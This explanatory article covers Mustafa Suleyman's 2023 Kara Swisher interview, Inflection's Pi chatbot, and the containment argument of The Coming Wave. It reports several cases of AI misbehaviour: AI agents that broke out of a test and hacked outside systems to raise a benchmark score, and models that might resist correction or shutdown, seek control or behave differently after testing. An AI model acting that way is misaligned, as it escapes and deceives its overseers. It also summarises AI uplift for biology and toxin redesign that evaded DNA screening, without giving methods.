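# Mustafa Suleyman's 2023 interview with Kara Swisher, and the containment argument of The Coming Wave

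## What is this episode, and who is speaking?

"Inflection AI: Personalized and More 'Woke' Than The 'TruthGPT' Elon Might Make" is an episode of Vox Media's *On with Kara Swisher*, an American interview podcast. It came out on 15 June 2023 and runs for one hour. The guest is Mustafa Suleyman, a British entrepreneur who cofounded the AI laboratory DeepMind and was then chief executive of the startup Inflection AI. Inflection had released its first product, a chatbot called Pi, six weeks before the episode.

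Suleyman also published a book, *The Coming Wave*, written with Michael Bhaskar, on 5 September 2023, twelve weeks after the episode. In it he argues that societies must learn to contain AI and synthetic biology (the design and construction of biological parts or organisms), by which he means keeping the ability to monitor, limit and if necessary stop them. The interview is interesting largely because Suleyman had a new AI product to promote and was about to publish a book of warnings about AI.

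### Suleyman's career

Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 with Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg. Peter Thiel's Founders Fund was among its backers, and Google bought the company in 2014 for £400 million, according to Fortune (2024). Suleyman held several posts at DeepMind over the next five years, then left for Google, where he became a vice president in 2019. In January 2022 he moved to Greylock, the venture capital firm where LinkedIn cofounder Reid Hoffman is a partner. Later that year he and Hoffman started Inflection with Karén Simonyan, a former DeepMind researcher. They wanted to build "personal AI", an assistant that would get to know one user over time and act in that user's interest.

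In March 2024 Microsoft hired Suleyman to run its AI operations and also took on Simonyan and some of Inflection's staff. Fortune (2024) called the move highly unusual. Suleyman still held the job on 17 September 2026, when Nilay Patel interviewed him for The Verge's *Microsoft AI CEO says AI threats are real* and asked, among other things, whether the industry needed to slow down.

These dates matter when comparing Suleyman's statements. In June 2023 he led a small company that competed with Google and OpenAI, and nine months later he worked for OpenAI's largest investor. He had a commercial interest in AI in both jobs, though not the same one, and in both he promoted AI while warning about it. At Davos in January 2024, while still at Inflection, he told CNBC that AI systems left entirely to the market were "fundamentally labor replacing tools", as Fortune reported. Few chief executives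 describe their own line of business that way, and it would be a mistake to treat his promotion or his warnings as insincere just because he does both.

### Swisher and her show

Kara Swisher has reported on the technology industry for more than three decades. In the Associated Press profile *Kara Swisher took Silicon Valley by force*, Sloan (2026) credits her with a "professed indifference to power" and gives two examples of what she did with that reputation: she persuaded longtime rivals Steve Jobs and Bill Gates to appear on stage together, and she once made Mark Zuckerberg so uncomfortable with her questions that he broke into a sweat. Fortune (2026) reports that Congressman Ro Khanna, who first appeared on her podcast in 2017, told the Associated Press that she was respected in tech circles then and has since become a larger cultural force. The article also notes that her interviews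 frequently produce revealing moments.

In 2023, *New York Magazine* and the Vox Media Podcast Network released *On with Kara Swisher* every Monday and Thursday. The publishers' blurb promises "no-holds-barred interviews" with powerful people, who Swisher says agree to come because smart people "like difficult questions." The blurb is advertising, and the profiles date from three years after the Suleyman episode. They make it likely that she pressed him, but they don't show how hard or on what.

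Nayeema Raza joined Swisher at the start of most episodes to discuss the week's news or the theme of the day, and the guest came on afterwards.

### What the hour covered

No transcript of the episode seems to be publicly available, so any account of its contents has to rely on the description Vox Media published with it. According to that description, Swisher and Raza begin by debating the merits of AI personal assistants, human personal assistants and "fake personal assistants" (a category left unexplained). The interview follows, so it must be somewhat shorter than the full hour.

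The producers list three subjects for the episode: whether Pi is "woke", the "conversion" of Geoffrey Hinton, and AI's potential to destroy humanity. Swisher may not have raised them in that order or given them equal time. Each subject stems from something that had happened in the previous two months.

The "woke" question came from Elon Musk. "Woke" originally meant alert to racial injustice, but by 2023 American conservatives used it mostly as an insult for progressive opinions of any kind. On 17 April 2023 Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later broke with it, told Tucker Carlson on Fox News that OpenAI was training its chatbot to be politically correct. He said he would start a rival called "TruthGPT", a "maximum truth-seeking AI".

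There is a real question behind the insult about how companies make chatbots. Developers first train a language model to predict text, using an enormous body of writing, and then train it further on examples and ratings of good and bad answers. Somebody has to decide what counts as a good answer when a user asks about abortion or immigration, or repeats a racist joke, and declining to answer is also a choice. A company that offers a companion for daily conversation will meet such cases constantly, so it was fair to ask Suleyman what Inflection had decided its chatbot should and shouldn't say.

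The episode's title is weak evidence of Suleyman's answer. In June 2023, nobody had built TruthGPT. Musk announced his company xAI that July, and its chatbot reached the public in November as Grok. Pi could hardly be more "woke" than a product that didn't exist, and the wording reads as a joke at Musk's expense. The show also covered Musk often. Swisher and Raza had devoted an episode to his management of Twitter on 18 May, and between late August and mid-September they released three more about him, including a repeat in which Raza asks Swisher how she came to admire him and then soured on him. His name in the title reflects the audience's interest in him more than what Suleyman came to discuss.

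Hinton's research on neural networks, over about four decades, laid much of the groundwork for present-day AI, and journalists routinely call him a "godfather" of the field. On 1 May 2023 *The New York Times* reported that he had left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI. Inflection released Pi the following day. Forbes mentioned the departure of Suleyman's former Google colleague in its launch coverage, *Inflection AI, Startup From Ex-DeepMind Leaders, Launches Pi*, and repeated Hinton's advice to compare the technology of five years earlier with that of the day and "propagate it forwards. That's scary."

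The producers use "conversion" to describe Hinton's change of mind about how near and how dangerous very capable AI might be. This was an obvious topic to ask Suleyman about, since he had worked at the same company, knew the same research, and had concluded that he should start another AI business.

The idea that AI could destroy humanity had moved from specialist circles into ordinary news by the time the episode came out. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement calling for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority, on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton signed it, as did Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Hassabis, Suleyman's old partner at DeepMind. The signatures showed that people building the technology took the possibility seriously. The statement did not include their reasons or how likely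 they thought extinction was, and the signers disagreed a good deal about both.

Three terms from that debate recur in everything Suleyman has said on the subject.

An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. People could survive such a collapse, for example under a worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow. The Center for AI Safety's statement mentioned only extinction.

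*Misalignment* is an AI system's pursuit of goals that its makers or users did not intend. A familiar, small-scale example is a system trained to raise customer ratings that learns to flatter customers rather than help them. The worry about extinction concerns far more capable systems, which might resist correction because it would interfere with the goals they had learned. In misuse, by contrast, the model does what a malicious user wants, such as helping a terrorist make a biological weapon. "AI's potential to destroy humanity" could refer to either danger, and the two call for different remedies, since better training methods do little about malicious users and limits on who may use a model do little to correct its goals.

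A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general AI models of its time. In June 2023 the usual example was OpenAI's GPT-4, then three months old, but by the end of 2026 GPT-4 was far behind the most capable models. Any rule for "frontier models" therefore applies to a changing set of systems, and whoever writes it has to say how to recognise them.

Regular listeners had already heard much of this debate about AI. On 15 May Swisher had interviewed Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission, about how her agency would deal with AI. The episode "A.I. Doomsday with Tristan Harris" followed ten days later. Harris, a cofounder of the Center for Humane Technology, wanted to slow the race between AI companies. Swisher and Raza opened that episode with Altman's testimony to the US Senate and a fake, AI-generated picture of the Pentagon in flames that had spread online. Suleyman was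 the first guest after Harris whose own company made chatbots, so he could answer the case for slowing down as someone a slowdown would affect.

### Why he was there

The dates and the episode description suggest that Suleyman came on the show to promote his chatbot, Pi, rather than *The Coming Wave*. When a guest of *On* had a book to sell, the producers generally named it, as they did for Ben Smith in April 2023, before his book came out, for Jake Tapper in July and for Naomi Klein in September. The description of the Suleyman episode mentions his company, his cofounders and his chatbot, but no book.

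The book was already public knowledge when the Swisher episode came out. The hosts of No Priors had discussed it with Suleyman five weeks earlier, on 11 May, in *Will Everyone Have a Personal AI?* That episode's description gives the book's title and a publication date of 12 September, a week later than the eventual one. Swisher did not have him back for the book's release. Her show's list has no episode with him between mid-August and late November 2023, when a book tour would have fallen. Klein's interview went out two days after his publication date.

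Suleyman, by then head of Microsoft AI, returned on 3 October 2024 for a conversation that Swisher recorded at the Lesbians Who Tech conference. The published description of *Microsoft AI CEO Mustafa Suleyman on AI "Friends", OpenAI "Siblings" and Climate Change* (2024) lists Microsoft's Copilot assistant, the company's relations with OpenAI, the energy that AI consumes and the idea of a personal AI, but not human extinction. Suleyman's stated goal was still to get beyond the text chatbot to a "smart friend", which is close to what he had offered with Pi sixteen months before.

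## What was Pi designed to do, and what became of it?

Pi was a chatbot designed, at first, almost entirely for conversation. In *DeepMind cofounder’s new A.I. chatbot is a good listener*, Suleyman told Kahn (2023) that it would not write code, school essays or marketing strategies, among other things. Rival companies were advertising how much their models could do. Suleyman presented Pi's limits as a safety measure that left it "more constrained and hopefully a little bit more safe". Inflection planned to add scheduling and other errands later.

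In a demonstration, Kahn told Pi about some pressing deadlines. It replied "Yikes! Deadlines can be so stressful", asked what they were and offered to help think them through. *Inflection AI, Startup From Ex-DeepMind Leaders, Launches Pi*, in Forbes, describes a similar exchange. When the reporter asked how to tell a boss about plans to quit, Pi asked why the user was leaving and whether they were sure. When pressed for specifics, such as how much notice to give, Pi suggested checking the contract. The reporter found Pi "relentlessly bland", and thought that was probably for the best.

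Pi's conversational manner owes something to Suleyman's first job. At 19 he worked on a telephone helpline for young British Muslims, which he described to No Priors as non-judgmental and non-directional. He said in the same interview that good conversation comes from a listener who, much like Pi, reflects back what you said, adds something new, asks follow-up questions and is occasionally a bit silly.

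Pi also remembered about 100 turns of conversation with a logged-in user across its website, its app and WhatsApp. ChatGPT at the time started every new chat with no memory of earlier ones. If a user planned a dinner party with Pi on one platform, Pi might later ask on another how it had gone.

Suleyman told Kahn that Pi was not a digital therapist. He said it would make this clear to anyone who tried to use it as one, and would recommend professional help if a user seemed at risk of self-harm. That boundary is hard to maintain for a product that invites people to vent after a bad week. Inflection declined to tell Forbes how it detected that a user was upset.

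### The safeguards and the company's legal form

On 10 May 2023, Suleyman and Hoffman explained their precautions on Greylock's podcast. The main one was Pi's training. People, and sometimes other copies of the model, produced examples of good and bad replies. The model then learned from tens of thousands, and in some cases millions, of side-by-side comparisons of two, three or four answers to the same question. Inflection also trained Pi to turn down romance politely but firmly, and to keep its replies short so that it had less chance to say something creepy.

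Hoffman thought social media companies had gone wrong by rewarding time spent on the site. If someone used Pi for only five minutes, he said, "that's great". Suleyman wanted Pi to make money without having to keep people engaged, and told Kahn that it would probably charge a subscription. Pi was still free, so the idea was untested. The idea also fits poorly with his hope, expressed in the same Greylock conversation, that people would come to have an "ever-present relationship" with their AI.

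Inflection was a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the business affects. Suleyman called the structure experimental and said it would not solve every problem. It is a fairly weak constraint because under the law of Delaware, where many American startups incorporate, only shareholders can sue to enforce the directors' duty, not users or the public.

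### Was Pi "woke"?

Musk had been criticizing ChatGPT for several months when he announced TruthGPT. In December 2022 he wrote on Twitter that training AI to be woke, "in other words, lie", was deadly. The following February he called it "a serious concern" that ChatGPT had written a poem admiring Joe Biden after declining to write one about Donald Trump. He objected both to unequal treatment of the two parties and to developers who, as he saw it, taught a model to give agreeable answers instead of true ones.

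"Truth-seeking" was supposed to fix this and much else. Musk told Tucker Carlson that an AI trying to understand the universe would be unlikely to annihilate humans, because we are an interesting part of it. He did not explain how to train an AI to seek truth on questions that facts alone cannot settle, such as whether abortion should be legal.

In practice, comparisons like Inflection's determine how a chatbot handles such questions. If the people judging answers prefer sympathy to bluntness, the model becomes sympathetic. If they tend to mark down one side's arguments as offensive, the model learns that too, whether or not anyone intended it. The text used to train a model before this stage also has leanings.

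No published text records Suleyman's answer to Swisher. Five weeks earlier, he had admitted on No Priors that Pi had already made "politically biased remarks" a couple of times, but he did not say which way they leaned. Inflection was measuring how even-handed Pi was, and he said it should never be dismissive or judgmental of its user, even if the user was racist, homophobic or misogynist. Critics of "woke" chatbots would probably have liked that rule, and many other people would have objected to it. Suleyman did not claim that any such rule was neutral. He called the idea that social media platforms were neutral "the big lie", and said AI companies should accept that they select what people see and be open about what they leave out.

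For *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations* (2025), Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall put 30 political questions to 24 models and asked about 10,000 Americans to judge pairs of answers. On 18 of the questions, respondents saw nearly all the models as leaning left. Republicans saw a stronger slant than Democrats did, but the two groups mostly agreed on its direction. Respondents rated OpenAI's models the most slanted, those of Musk's company xAI the second most left-leaning, and Google's the least slanted. They saw less slant when the researchers told the models to be neutral.

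These results give some support to Musk's complaint about OpenAI, and they suggest that promising to seek the truth doesn't remove the problem. But they concern how answers look to readers, and an answer can seem left-leaning to most Americans and still be accurate. The study did not try to separate perceived slant from inaccuracy.

### The forecast about hallucinations

Chatbots also "hallucinate", meaning they present false statements as fact. Soon after Pi's launch, two Forbes reporters asked it about their colleague Alex Konrad, and it mixed up his biography with that of John Carreyrou, who exposed the blood-testing company Theranos.

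In June 2023, the month of the Swisher episode, Suleyman predicted on Twitter that hallucinations would be "largely eliminated by 2025". According to Crovitz's *AI gets accurate*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for his warnings about AI, replied "Bet?", and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus offered to bet $25,000. Marcus later reported that Suleyman had defined "largely eliminated" to allow a model to be wrong 20% of the time, a much easier target than most readers of the post would have imagined.

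Others thought hallucinations might be permanent. O'Brien (2023), in *Tech experts are starting to doubt that ChatGPT and A.I. ‘hallucinations’ will…*, quoted "This isn't fixable" in his headline that August. In June 2025, as the deadline arrived, Axios' *Why AI is still making things up* (2025) blamed developers for putting speed and scale ahead of accuracy.

The testing firm Artificial Analysis has more recent figures. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) reported a "hallucination rate" of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, published a month earlier, reported 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

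Artificial Analysis bases GPT-6.2 Astra's 59% hallucination rate only on the questions the model failed to answer correctly, and counts how often it gave a wrong answer instead of admitting that it did not know. The figure therefore does not mean that most of what the model says is false. A model that gets 70 out of 100 questions right, gets 18 wrong and declines the other 12 has a hallucination rate of 18 out of 30, or 60%, although only 18% of its responses were wrong. A model that declined every question would be useless but have a perfect score of zero.

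If Suleyman's 20% meant the share of all answers that are wrong, it is therefore a different quantity from the hallucination rate. A model with a hallucination rate of 59% stays under 20% wrong overall only if it answers about two-thirds of the questions correctly. Gemini 4 Argon, with a rate of 4%, would stay under 20% on this test however few questions it answered correctly.

The forecast was wrong as most people would have read it. Almost a year after the end of 2025, one of the strongest models still guessed more often than not when it didn't know the answer. On the looser definition, whether the forecast was right depends on how hard the questions are. Argon's score also counts against the view that nothing can be done, since it shows that a leading developer can train a model to hold back from guessing.

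### How Inflection gave up on Pi

Two weeks after the Swisher episode, Inflection announced that it had raised $1.3 billion from investors including Microsoft and the chipmaker Nvidia, on top of an earlier $225 million. On 19 March 2024 Microsoft announced that it had hired Suleyman. Fortune reported that Inflection would now turn from the consumer version of Pi to custom chatbots for businesses, even though the company said millions of people used Pi each week.

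Microsoft paid Inflection $650 million for licensing rights and hired most of its staff, according to the producers of On with Kara Swisher. It did not buy the company or take shares in it as part of the deal, so Inflection continued to exist, but without the people who had built Pi. Hoffman also sat on Microsoft's board, and Fortune asked how the deal had come about. He wrote on LinkedIn that all of Inflection's investors would have "a good outcome".

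The people who had been confiding in Pi did less well than Inflection's investors. Because Inflection was a public benefit corporation, its directors had a legal duty to consider more than the shareholders, but they still agreed to a deal that paid investors and moved the company away from its users. Perhaps a small firm could not have afforded the computing needed to compete with OpenAI and Google for much longer, in which case that duty could not have protected Pi.

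### From companion to warning

Suleyman took the idea behind Pi to Microsoft. He had told Forbes in 2023 that a personal AI was "on your team, it's in your corner". In *An AI companion for everyone*, Suleyman (2024) promised that Copilot, Microsoft's assistant, would be "in your corner, by your side". He said it would take notes at a doctor's appointment, help plan a child's birthday party, and talk over a hard decision at the end of the day. He published this on 1 October, two days before Swisher released the interview about building a "smart friend". Microsoft also gave Copilot a longer memory and more personalisation. In Big Technology's *Microsoft AI CEO Mustafa Suleyman*, he said that personality was the main way AI companies would set their products apart.

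In August 2025, Suleyman (2025) warned in *Seemingly Conscious AI is Coming* that companies would soon be able to build systems that show every outward sign of consciousness, whether or not they were conscious. He feared that many people would believe the illusion and start campaigning for AI rights and even citizenship. He argued that developers should build AI "for people; not to be a person", and in a passage that the programmer Willison (2025) reposted, he asked them to keep "markers of consciousness" to a minimum. He said an AI should not claim to suffer or to feel shame or jealousy. In a newspaper column with the same title the next month, he called the question of whether AI could really be conscious a distraction.

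A year later he no longer treated that question as a distraction. Suleyman (2026) wrote that "AIs are not conscious" in *A warning about ‘model welfare’*, an essay aimed at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Model welfare means considering an AI system's interests in case it has any. Dastin (2026) reports in *Microsoft AI chief calls out Anthropic’s approach to AI consciousness* that Suleyman said he shared Anthropic's focus on managing AI safely but objected to how it trains Claude.

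Anthropic published Claude's constitution, a document it uses in training, in January 2026. In it, the company says it does not know whether Claude is a moral patient, meaning a being whose interests count morally for their own sake, but considers the question "live enough to warrant caution". It has acted on that view in modest ways. In February it interviewed a retiring model, Claude Opus 3, about its preferences, and gave the model a blog when it asked to keep publishing its reflections. In October it banned "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" toward its models, a rule that applies only in extreme cases.

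Suleyman thinks Anthropic's reasoning is circular. The company trains Claude on text saying that its moral status is uncertain, Claude repeats this, and people then treat the repetition as a sign of an inner self. He is right that Claude's statements about itself prove very little. But the same is true of a model trained to deny having feelings, and Anthropic can argue for caution without relying on Claude's word, as long as the science remains open. Suleyman concedes that it is "not settled", but argues that consciousness probably requires a living body. He may well be correct, but his argument better supports calling AI consciousness "very unlikely" than flatly denying it, as he does.

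His more serious objection is that a model that believes it has rights may resist the people trying to correct it or shut it down. He repeated this in a podcast interview that TechSpot's *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings* (2026) covered on 1 December, where he called protecting model welfare "very dangerous" and pointed to Anthropic's advice that Claude may act as a conscientious objector. Anthropic's constitution also requires Claude to object openly and never use deception or sabotage to resist human oversight. Whether training can reliably produce that combination is an open question, and the example in Suleyman's essay doesn't help to answer it. He describes some 1,200 AI agents that broke out of a test and hacked into outside systems, then asks readers to imagine that they had also believed in their own rights. The incident is alarming, but the agents did this without any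 such belief and, by his account, to get a better benchmark score.

In principle, someone who builds companions can consistently warn against AI that seems conscious, because an assistant can be warm and attentive without claiming to suffer. Suleyman made this distinction well before 2025. He told Greylock that an AI is "an 'it'", a piece of software, and that Pi should keep a style distinct from its user's. When he typed to Pi, in front of a Forbes reporter, that he was preparing a presentation about it, Pi asked whether he was pulling its "non-existent leg". The joke reminds the user that Pi has no body, but it also imitates surprise.

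Francesca Rossi, who works on AI ethics at IBM, points out that natural language, memory and empathy are each useful on their own but "create a seemingly conscious AI" when a developer combines them. Pi had all three, and Suleyman has promised them for Copilot. Disclaimers may do little to prevent that impression. TechSpot cites a University of Waterloo survey of 300 Americans in which 67% attributed some degree of consciousness to ChatGPT, even though it routinely told users it had no feelings. Frequent users were more likely to do so, but a survey can't establish that using the chatbot changed their minds.

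Suleyman's position is weakest where he criticises Anthropic for Claude's manner. His 2026 essay includes Claude's "acting like a colleague or friend" among the human traits that worry him, but he told Swisher in their 2023 interview that he wanted to build a friend.

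## How dangerous did Suleyman think AI was, and what did he mean by containment?

In 2023 Suleyman thought AI might threaten humanity's survival within about ten years, but he wanted people to talk about that risk much less. He had signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction. On 14 June, the day before the Swisher episode came out, CNN reported that 42% of chief executives surveyed at a Yale summit believed AI could destroy humanity within five to ten years. Suleyman complained on Twitter about CNN's "all out alarmism", which he called "totally ridiculous".

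Hinton had once expected AI to take another 30 to 50 years, or longer, to become smarter than people. In the spring of 2023 he cut that to between 5 and 20 years, without much confidence, because he had changed his mind about how well digital systems learn. A developer can train many identical copies of a model on different data and then pool what they learn, whereas people pass on knowledge slowly, through words. He also argued that more control helps with almost any goal, so a capable system might seek control even if nobody asked it to, and might talk people out of stopping it. TIME's *Geoffrey Hinton* later reported that experts expect AI to far surpass humans at almost everything, including persuasion, within 20 years.

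Suleyman's timescale was similar. In September 2023 he told 80,000 Hours, a podcast with many listeners in AI safety, that he gave "a nontrivial percentage to some kind of existential threat over a decade". But he didn't believe that a model would escape, deceive people and gather resources simply because it had become more capable, and he called such talk anthropomorphism. Hinton's argument, though, requires only a system that pursues a goal and can work out that gaining control would help, not one with human-like motives.

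Suleyman had a stronger case when he said that the chatbots of 2023 did not pursue goals in this way. He thought the risk would rise when developers built models that set their own goals, acted without supervision or rewrote their own code. He said Inflection was not working on autonomy or self-improvement.

When the interviewer, Rob Wiblin, asked whether misalignment was still urgent, Suleyman apologised for seeming to trivialise it. He called it "super critical" and said the field needed ten times as many people. He objected to discussing it in public on tactical grounds, because policymakers who heard about superintelligence, or about an imaginary AI that turns the world into paperclips, decided the subject was not for them. National security officials, by contrast, readily understood talk of misuse.

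This is sensible advice about lobbying, but it doesn't fully explain what he said elsewhere. In August, Sam Harris's *Can We Contain Artificial Intelligence?* (2023) discussed "superintelligence" as a distraction from more pressing problems. Fortune (2023) reported that in mid-September Suleyman told MIT Technology Review that "the existential-risk stuff has been a completely bonkers distraction" from matters such as privacy, bias and facial recognition. A month later he told the Economic Club of New York that bias, hallucinations and election misinformation mattered, but that the larger question was what happens when cheap AI lets anybody "wield state-like powers". He has been most consistent about this last danger, which is the main subject of his book.

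### Inflection's plan for misalignment

In 2023, some people in AI safety complained that Inflection treated safety as an ordinary product matter. They thought the company was well behind Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind in planning for misalignment, and perhaps did not realise that it needed a plan.

Suleyman came closest to replying in his conversation with 80,000 Hours. He said that because of Pi's training, none of the known tricks for making chatbots break their rules worked on it. He also said that larger models had turned out to be easier to steer, and that Inflection had advanced the state of the art in alignment, though it had published nothing on the subject. These claims are about whether a chatbot behaves as its makers want today. The critics were asking about a far more capable system that might behave well in tests and differently afterwards, and he had no specific plan for that.

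Wiblin also asked whether Inflection was speeding up a race that Suleyman claimed to fear. Inflection expected to train models 100 times larger than the frontier models of the time within 18 months. Suleyman answered that a bigger chatbot was not dangerous in itself, and that others would build such models whether or not he took part.

### Humanist superintelligence

Suleyman said of Inflection in that interview, "We're not trying to build a superintelligence." In November 2025 he announced a Superintelligence Team at Microsoft. The change is partly explained by Microsoft's deal with OpenAI, which Bloomberg reported had restricted his work until the two companies revised it.

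He calls the goal "humanist superintelligence", and in *Toward Humanist Superintelligence* (2025) he asked for AI that supports humanity and does not "sideline" it. His definitions of superintelligence vary. In *Mustafa Suleyman warns against the creation of entirely unbounded, autonomous advanced AI*, it is the point where AI exceeds human-level performance at all tasks. In December 2025 he told Bloomberg that the industry meant a system better than "all humans combined", a much more demanding standard. He promised that Microsoft would stop developing any system that might "run away from us" until it could prove the system safe, and called containment and alignment "red lines".

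His list of dangerous capabilities and his timeline had hardly changed since 2023. Ten years from 2023 is 2033, which falls within the 2030 to 2035 range implied by the "five years — maybe 10" he gave Bloomberg. But he had become more willing to build superintelligence. In *Microsoft's AI chief says superintelligence is near, but won't take your job*, he called it "just around the corner" and probably the most valuable technology of all time.

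The promise to stop is welcome, but it conflicts with his defence of Inflection. If one company's restraint makes no difference because its rivals will carry on, Microsoft would have the same excuse for crossing a red line.

### The argument of *The Coming Wave*

In *The Coming Wave*, Suleyman and Bhaskar use "the coming wave" to mean the cluster of new technologies centred on AI and synthetic biology. They begin with history and argue that it looks impossible to contain the wave through technical, social and legal controls that work together.

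Useful technologies spread because demand brings down their price, and lower prices bring in more users. Carl Benz had sold only 69 cars by 1893, but today the world has some two billion combustion engines. Suleyman notes in *Containment for AI* (2024) that printing spread from a single workshop in Mainz to about 1,000 presses across Europe in 50 years. Inventors also lose control of what others do with their work. In *From the Page* (2025), an excerpt from *The Coming Wave*, Suleyman recalls that Thomas Edison meant the phonograph to record people's thoughts and help the blind, and was horrified that most buyers wanted music.

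Suleyman and Bhaskar then name four features that make this wave harder to contain than earlier ones. *Asymmetry* means that a small group, or even one person, can have an enormous effect. *Hyper-evolution* means that the technologies improve very fast, which leaves regulators little time to react. The technologies are also *omni-use*, so a rule against harmful uses tends to restrict good ones too. Finally, they have growing *autonomy*, which means they can act without constant human direction. A reviewer for NDU Press (2025), the publisher of the US National Defense University, notes that falling costs magnify all four.

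Powerful incentives push the technologies forward. States fear falling behind, and The Coming Wave reports that China's research spending rose from 12% of the American level to 90% by 2020. Scientists build careers on publishing, so discoveries spread quickly. Companies expect huge profits, and societies want help with problems such as disease and climate change. Ego also drives researchers, who want to make history. The book argues that a government could restrain its own companies and laboratories but would still have rivals.

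This leads to what Suleyman and his co-author call the dilemma. If powerful tools spread freely, somebody will eventually cause a catastrophe, perhaps an engineered pandemic. Governments could try to prevent this by watching everyone all the time, but that would produce a dystopia. They also think societies can't just refuse the technology, because populations will shrink and resources will run short, so a society that stops innovating will decline and may collapse. They concede that some readers might call this a trilemma. They hope for a "narrow path" between openness and control, but they expect the wave to weaken the nation-state, which would have to keep to that path.

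The argument's weakest step is its claim about stagnation. A country that banned one kind of pathogen research, or delayed one generation of AI models, would still have the rest of science. *The Coming Wave* shows that giving up innovation altogether would be disastrous, but few people propose that. Captain Brad Worley, who reviewed the book for Air University, makes the related criticism that Suleyman dwells on the worst cases and leaves out the possibility that societies will adapt gradually.

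### An example: DNA made to order

Shortly before the Covid-19 pandemic, Suleyman attended a university seminar on technological risk. Suleyman and Bhaskar write that a professor there showed that the price of DNA printers had fallen to a few tens of thousands of dollars, which a hobbyist working in a garage could afford. The professor warned that someone could soon create a pathogen worse than any in nature, and that one person probably already had "the capacity to kill a billion people".

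The asymmetry is that a few people could harm a great many. Suleyman told the Economic Club of New York that falling costs would eventually put the technology within reach of even the one person in 100 million who wanted to engineer a worse Covid. That is about 80 people in a world of eight billion. Falling prices also show the hyper-evolution. Sequencing a human genome cost $1 billion in 2003 and under $1,000 by 2022, and Suleyman expected desktop DNA printers, then about $20,000, to become roughly ten times cheaper within five years. The printers are omni-use because biologists also need made-to-order DNA for ordinary medical research. Autonomy applies less well to the printer, which needs an operator, but a released virus copies itself and evolves without human control.

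Suleyman thought AI would give people without training a "coach". But he conceded to 80,000 Hours that much of the relevant knowledge was already online, and that Llama 2, a model Meta had released for anyone to download, had not materially raised the risk.

Later evidence on AI as a coach is mixed. In 2025 the *Virology Capabilities Test* put questions about practical laboratory problems to AI models and expert virologists. OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8%, while the experts averaged 22.1% on questions matched to their own specialities. That May, Anthropic put stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would help a novice make a biological weapon. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) tested laboratory work itself, in a trial where 153 beginners attempted tasks related to virus research. Only 5.2% of those with AI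 help completed the core sequence, against 6.6% of those with only the internet. So few people succeeded that the trial could not exclude a modest benefit, and the models it tested are now well out of date. Still, it suggests that the professor was wrong to treat motivation as the only thing missing.

The obvious safeguard is for companies that sell DNA to check each order against known dangerous sequences. Suleyman and Bhaskar want this for all DNA synthesis. In October 2025, a team led by Microsoft scientists reported in *Science* that AI tools could redesign toxins so that screening software often missed them. The team worked with the software's makers on a fix, which caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work. They did the study on computers and made no toxins. The redesigned toxins are an example of hyper-evolution, though defenders caught up within months.

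The law has moved more slowly. The American screening framework of 2024 covered only buyers with federal research funding. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to replace it within 90 days, and they missed the deadline. Desktop DNA printers are another gap, because their owners can make DNA without ordering it from a company, so it goes unscreened unless manufacturers build the check into the machine.

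### Do nuclear weapons count for or against him?

Nuclear weapons are the obvious counterexample to the claim that technologies always spread, since only nine states have them eighty years after Hiroshima. In *Containment for AI*, Suleyman calls them at best "a very partial and uneasy exception". He points to the thousands of warheads still deployed, the near-accidents, and the nuclear material that went missing from a US government employee's car in 2017.

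Those are good reasons to worry about nuclear weapons, but they don't support a law that every technology spreads everywhere. States have limited this technology for decades, and his definition of containment includes limiting a technology. He gave a better answer at the Economic Club of New York, where he said nuclear weapons are unusual because they are very expensive, they require large plants that others can see, uranium-235 is scarce, and the bombing of two cities created a taboo.

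AI has some of these properties during training, because training a frontier model takes many advanced chips in large data centres. Suleyman relied on this when he said that humans could keep control because AI runs on chips and fibre-optic cables, according to Axios' *AI pioneer Mustafa Suleyman* (2023). Only 19% of the 213 AI experts in a survey for Axios were confident that humans would stay in control. Once trained, a model is a file that anyone who obtains it can copy. The nuclear precedent therefore gives some hope of controlling who builds the largest models, but much less of controlling who uses them afterwards.

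### Can containment be both impossible and necessary?

Suleyman titled the first chapter of the book "Containment Is Not Possible" and ended it by saying that "containment must be possible". Carl Mitcham and Lukas Fuchs (2024), in *AI's Wave*, estimate that he spends three-quarters of the book on the first claim. They find many of his remedies "deeply naive and unrealistic". For example, he proposes an Apollo programme for AI safety, but they think AI safety is more like ending poverty than reaching the moon, which was a well-defined engineering problem. Worley similarly thinks that Suleyman undermines his own appeal by showing how often containment has failed. *Keeping AIs in Their Box*, a review in Diplomatic Courier, expects political inertia and geopolitics to get in the way.

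Suleyman answers that a contradictory view is "the most honest assessment of where we are". He and Bhaskar also limit the pessimistic half by saying that containment is not possible "in our current world", which leaves room for different institutions to achieve it. That makes the two claims consistent, but it doesn't make the second one true, because needing containment isn't evidence that it can be achieved.

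Much of the apparent contradiction arises because Suleyman uses "containment" to mean both preventing a technology from spreading and keeping a widespread technology reasonably safe. The book lists aeroplanes among the technologies that inevitably spread. Yet Suleyman told Axios that strict licensing had contained aircraft successfully, and told the Economic Club that most new technologies are contained "by default". Aircraft were contained only in the second sense, because they spread but were kept reasonably safe. His historical evidence mainly shows that preventing spread is hard, while most of his hopes rest on the easier task of keeping technologies safe once they have spread. That may not be enough for engineered pathogens, where one failure could kill millions, and he accepts that a few things do need to be sealed off completely.

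### Pessimism aversion

Suleyman and Bhaskar call the habit of dismissing such warnings "pessimism aversion", which they define as the tendency, particularly among elites, to ignore or play down stories that seem too negative. After the DNA seminar, they write, the participants raised hurried objections and then went out for pizza. When Suleyman warned a dozen technology leaders about job losses some years earlier, ending with a picture of the townspeople in *The Simpsons* carrying clubs and torches, they responded with blank stares.

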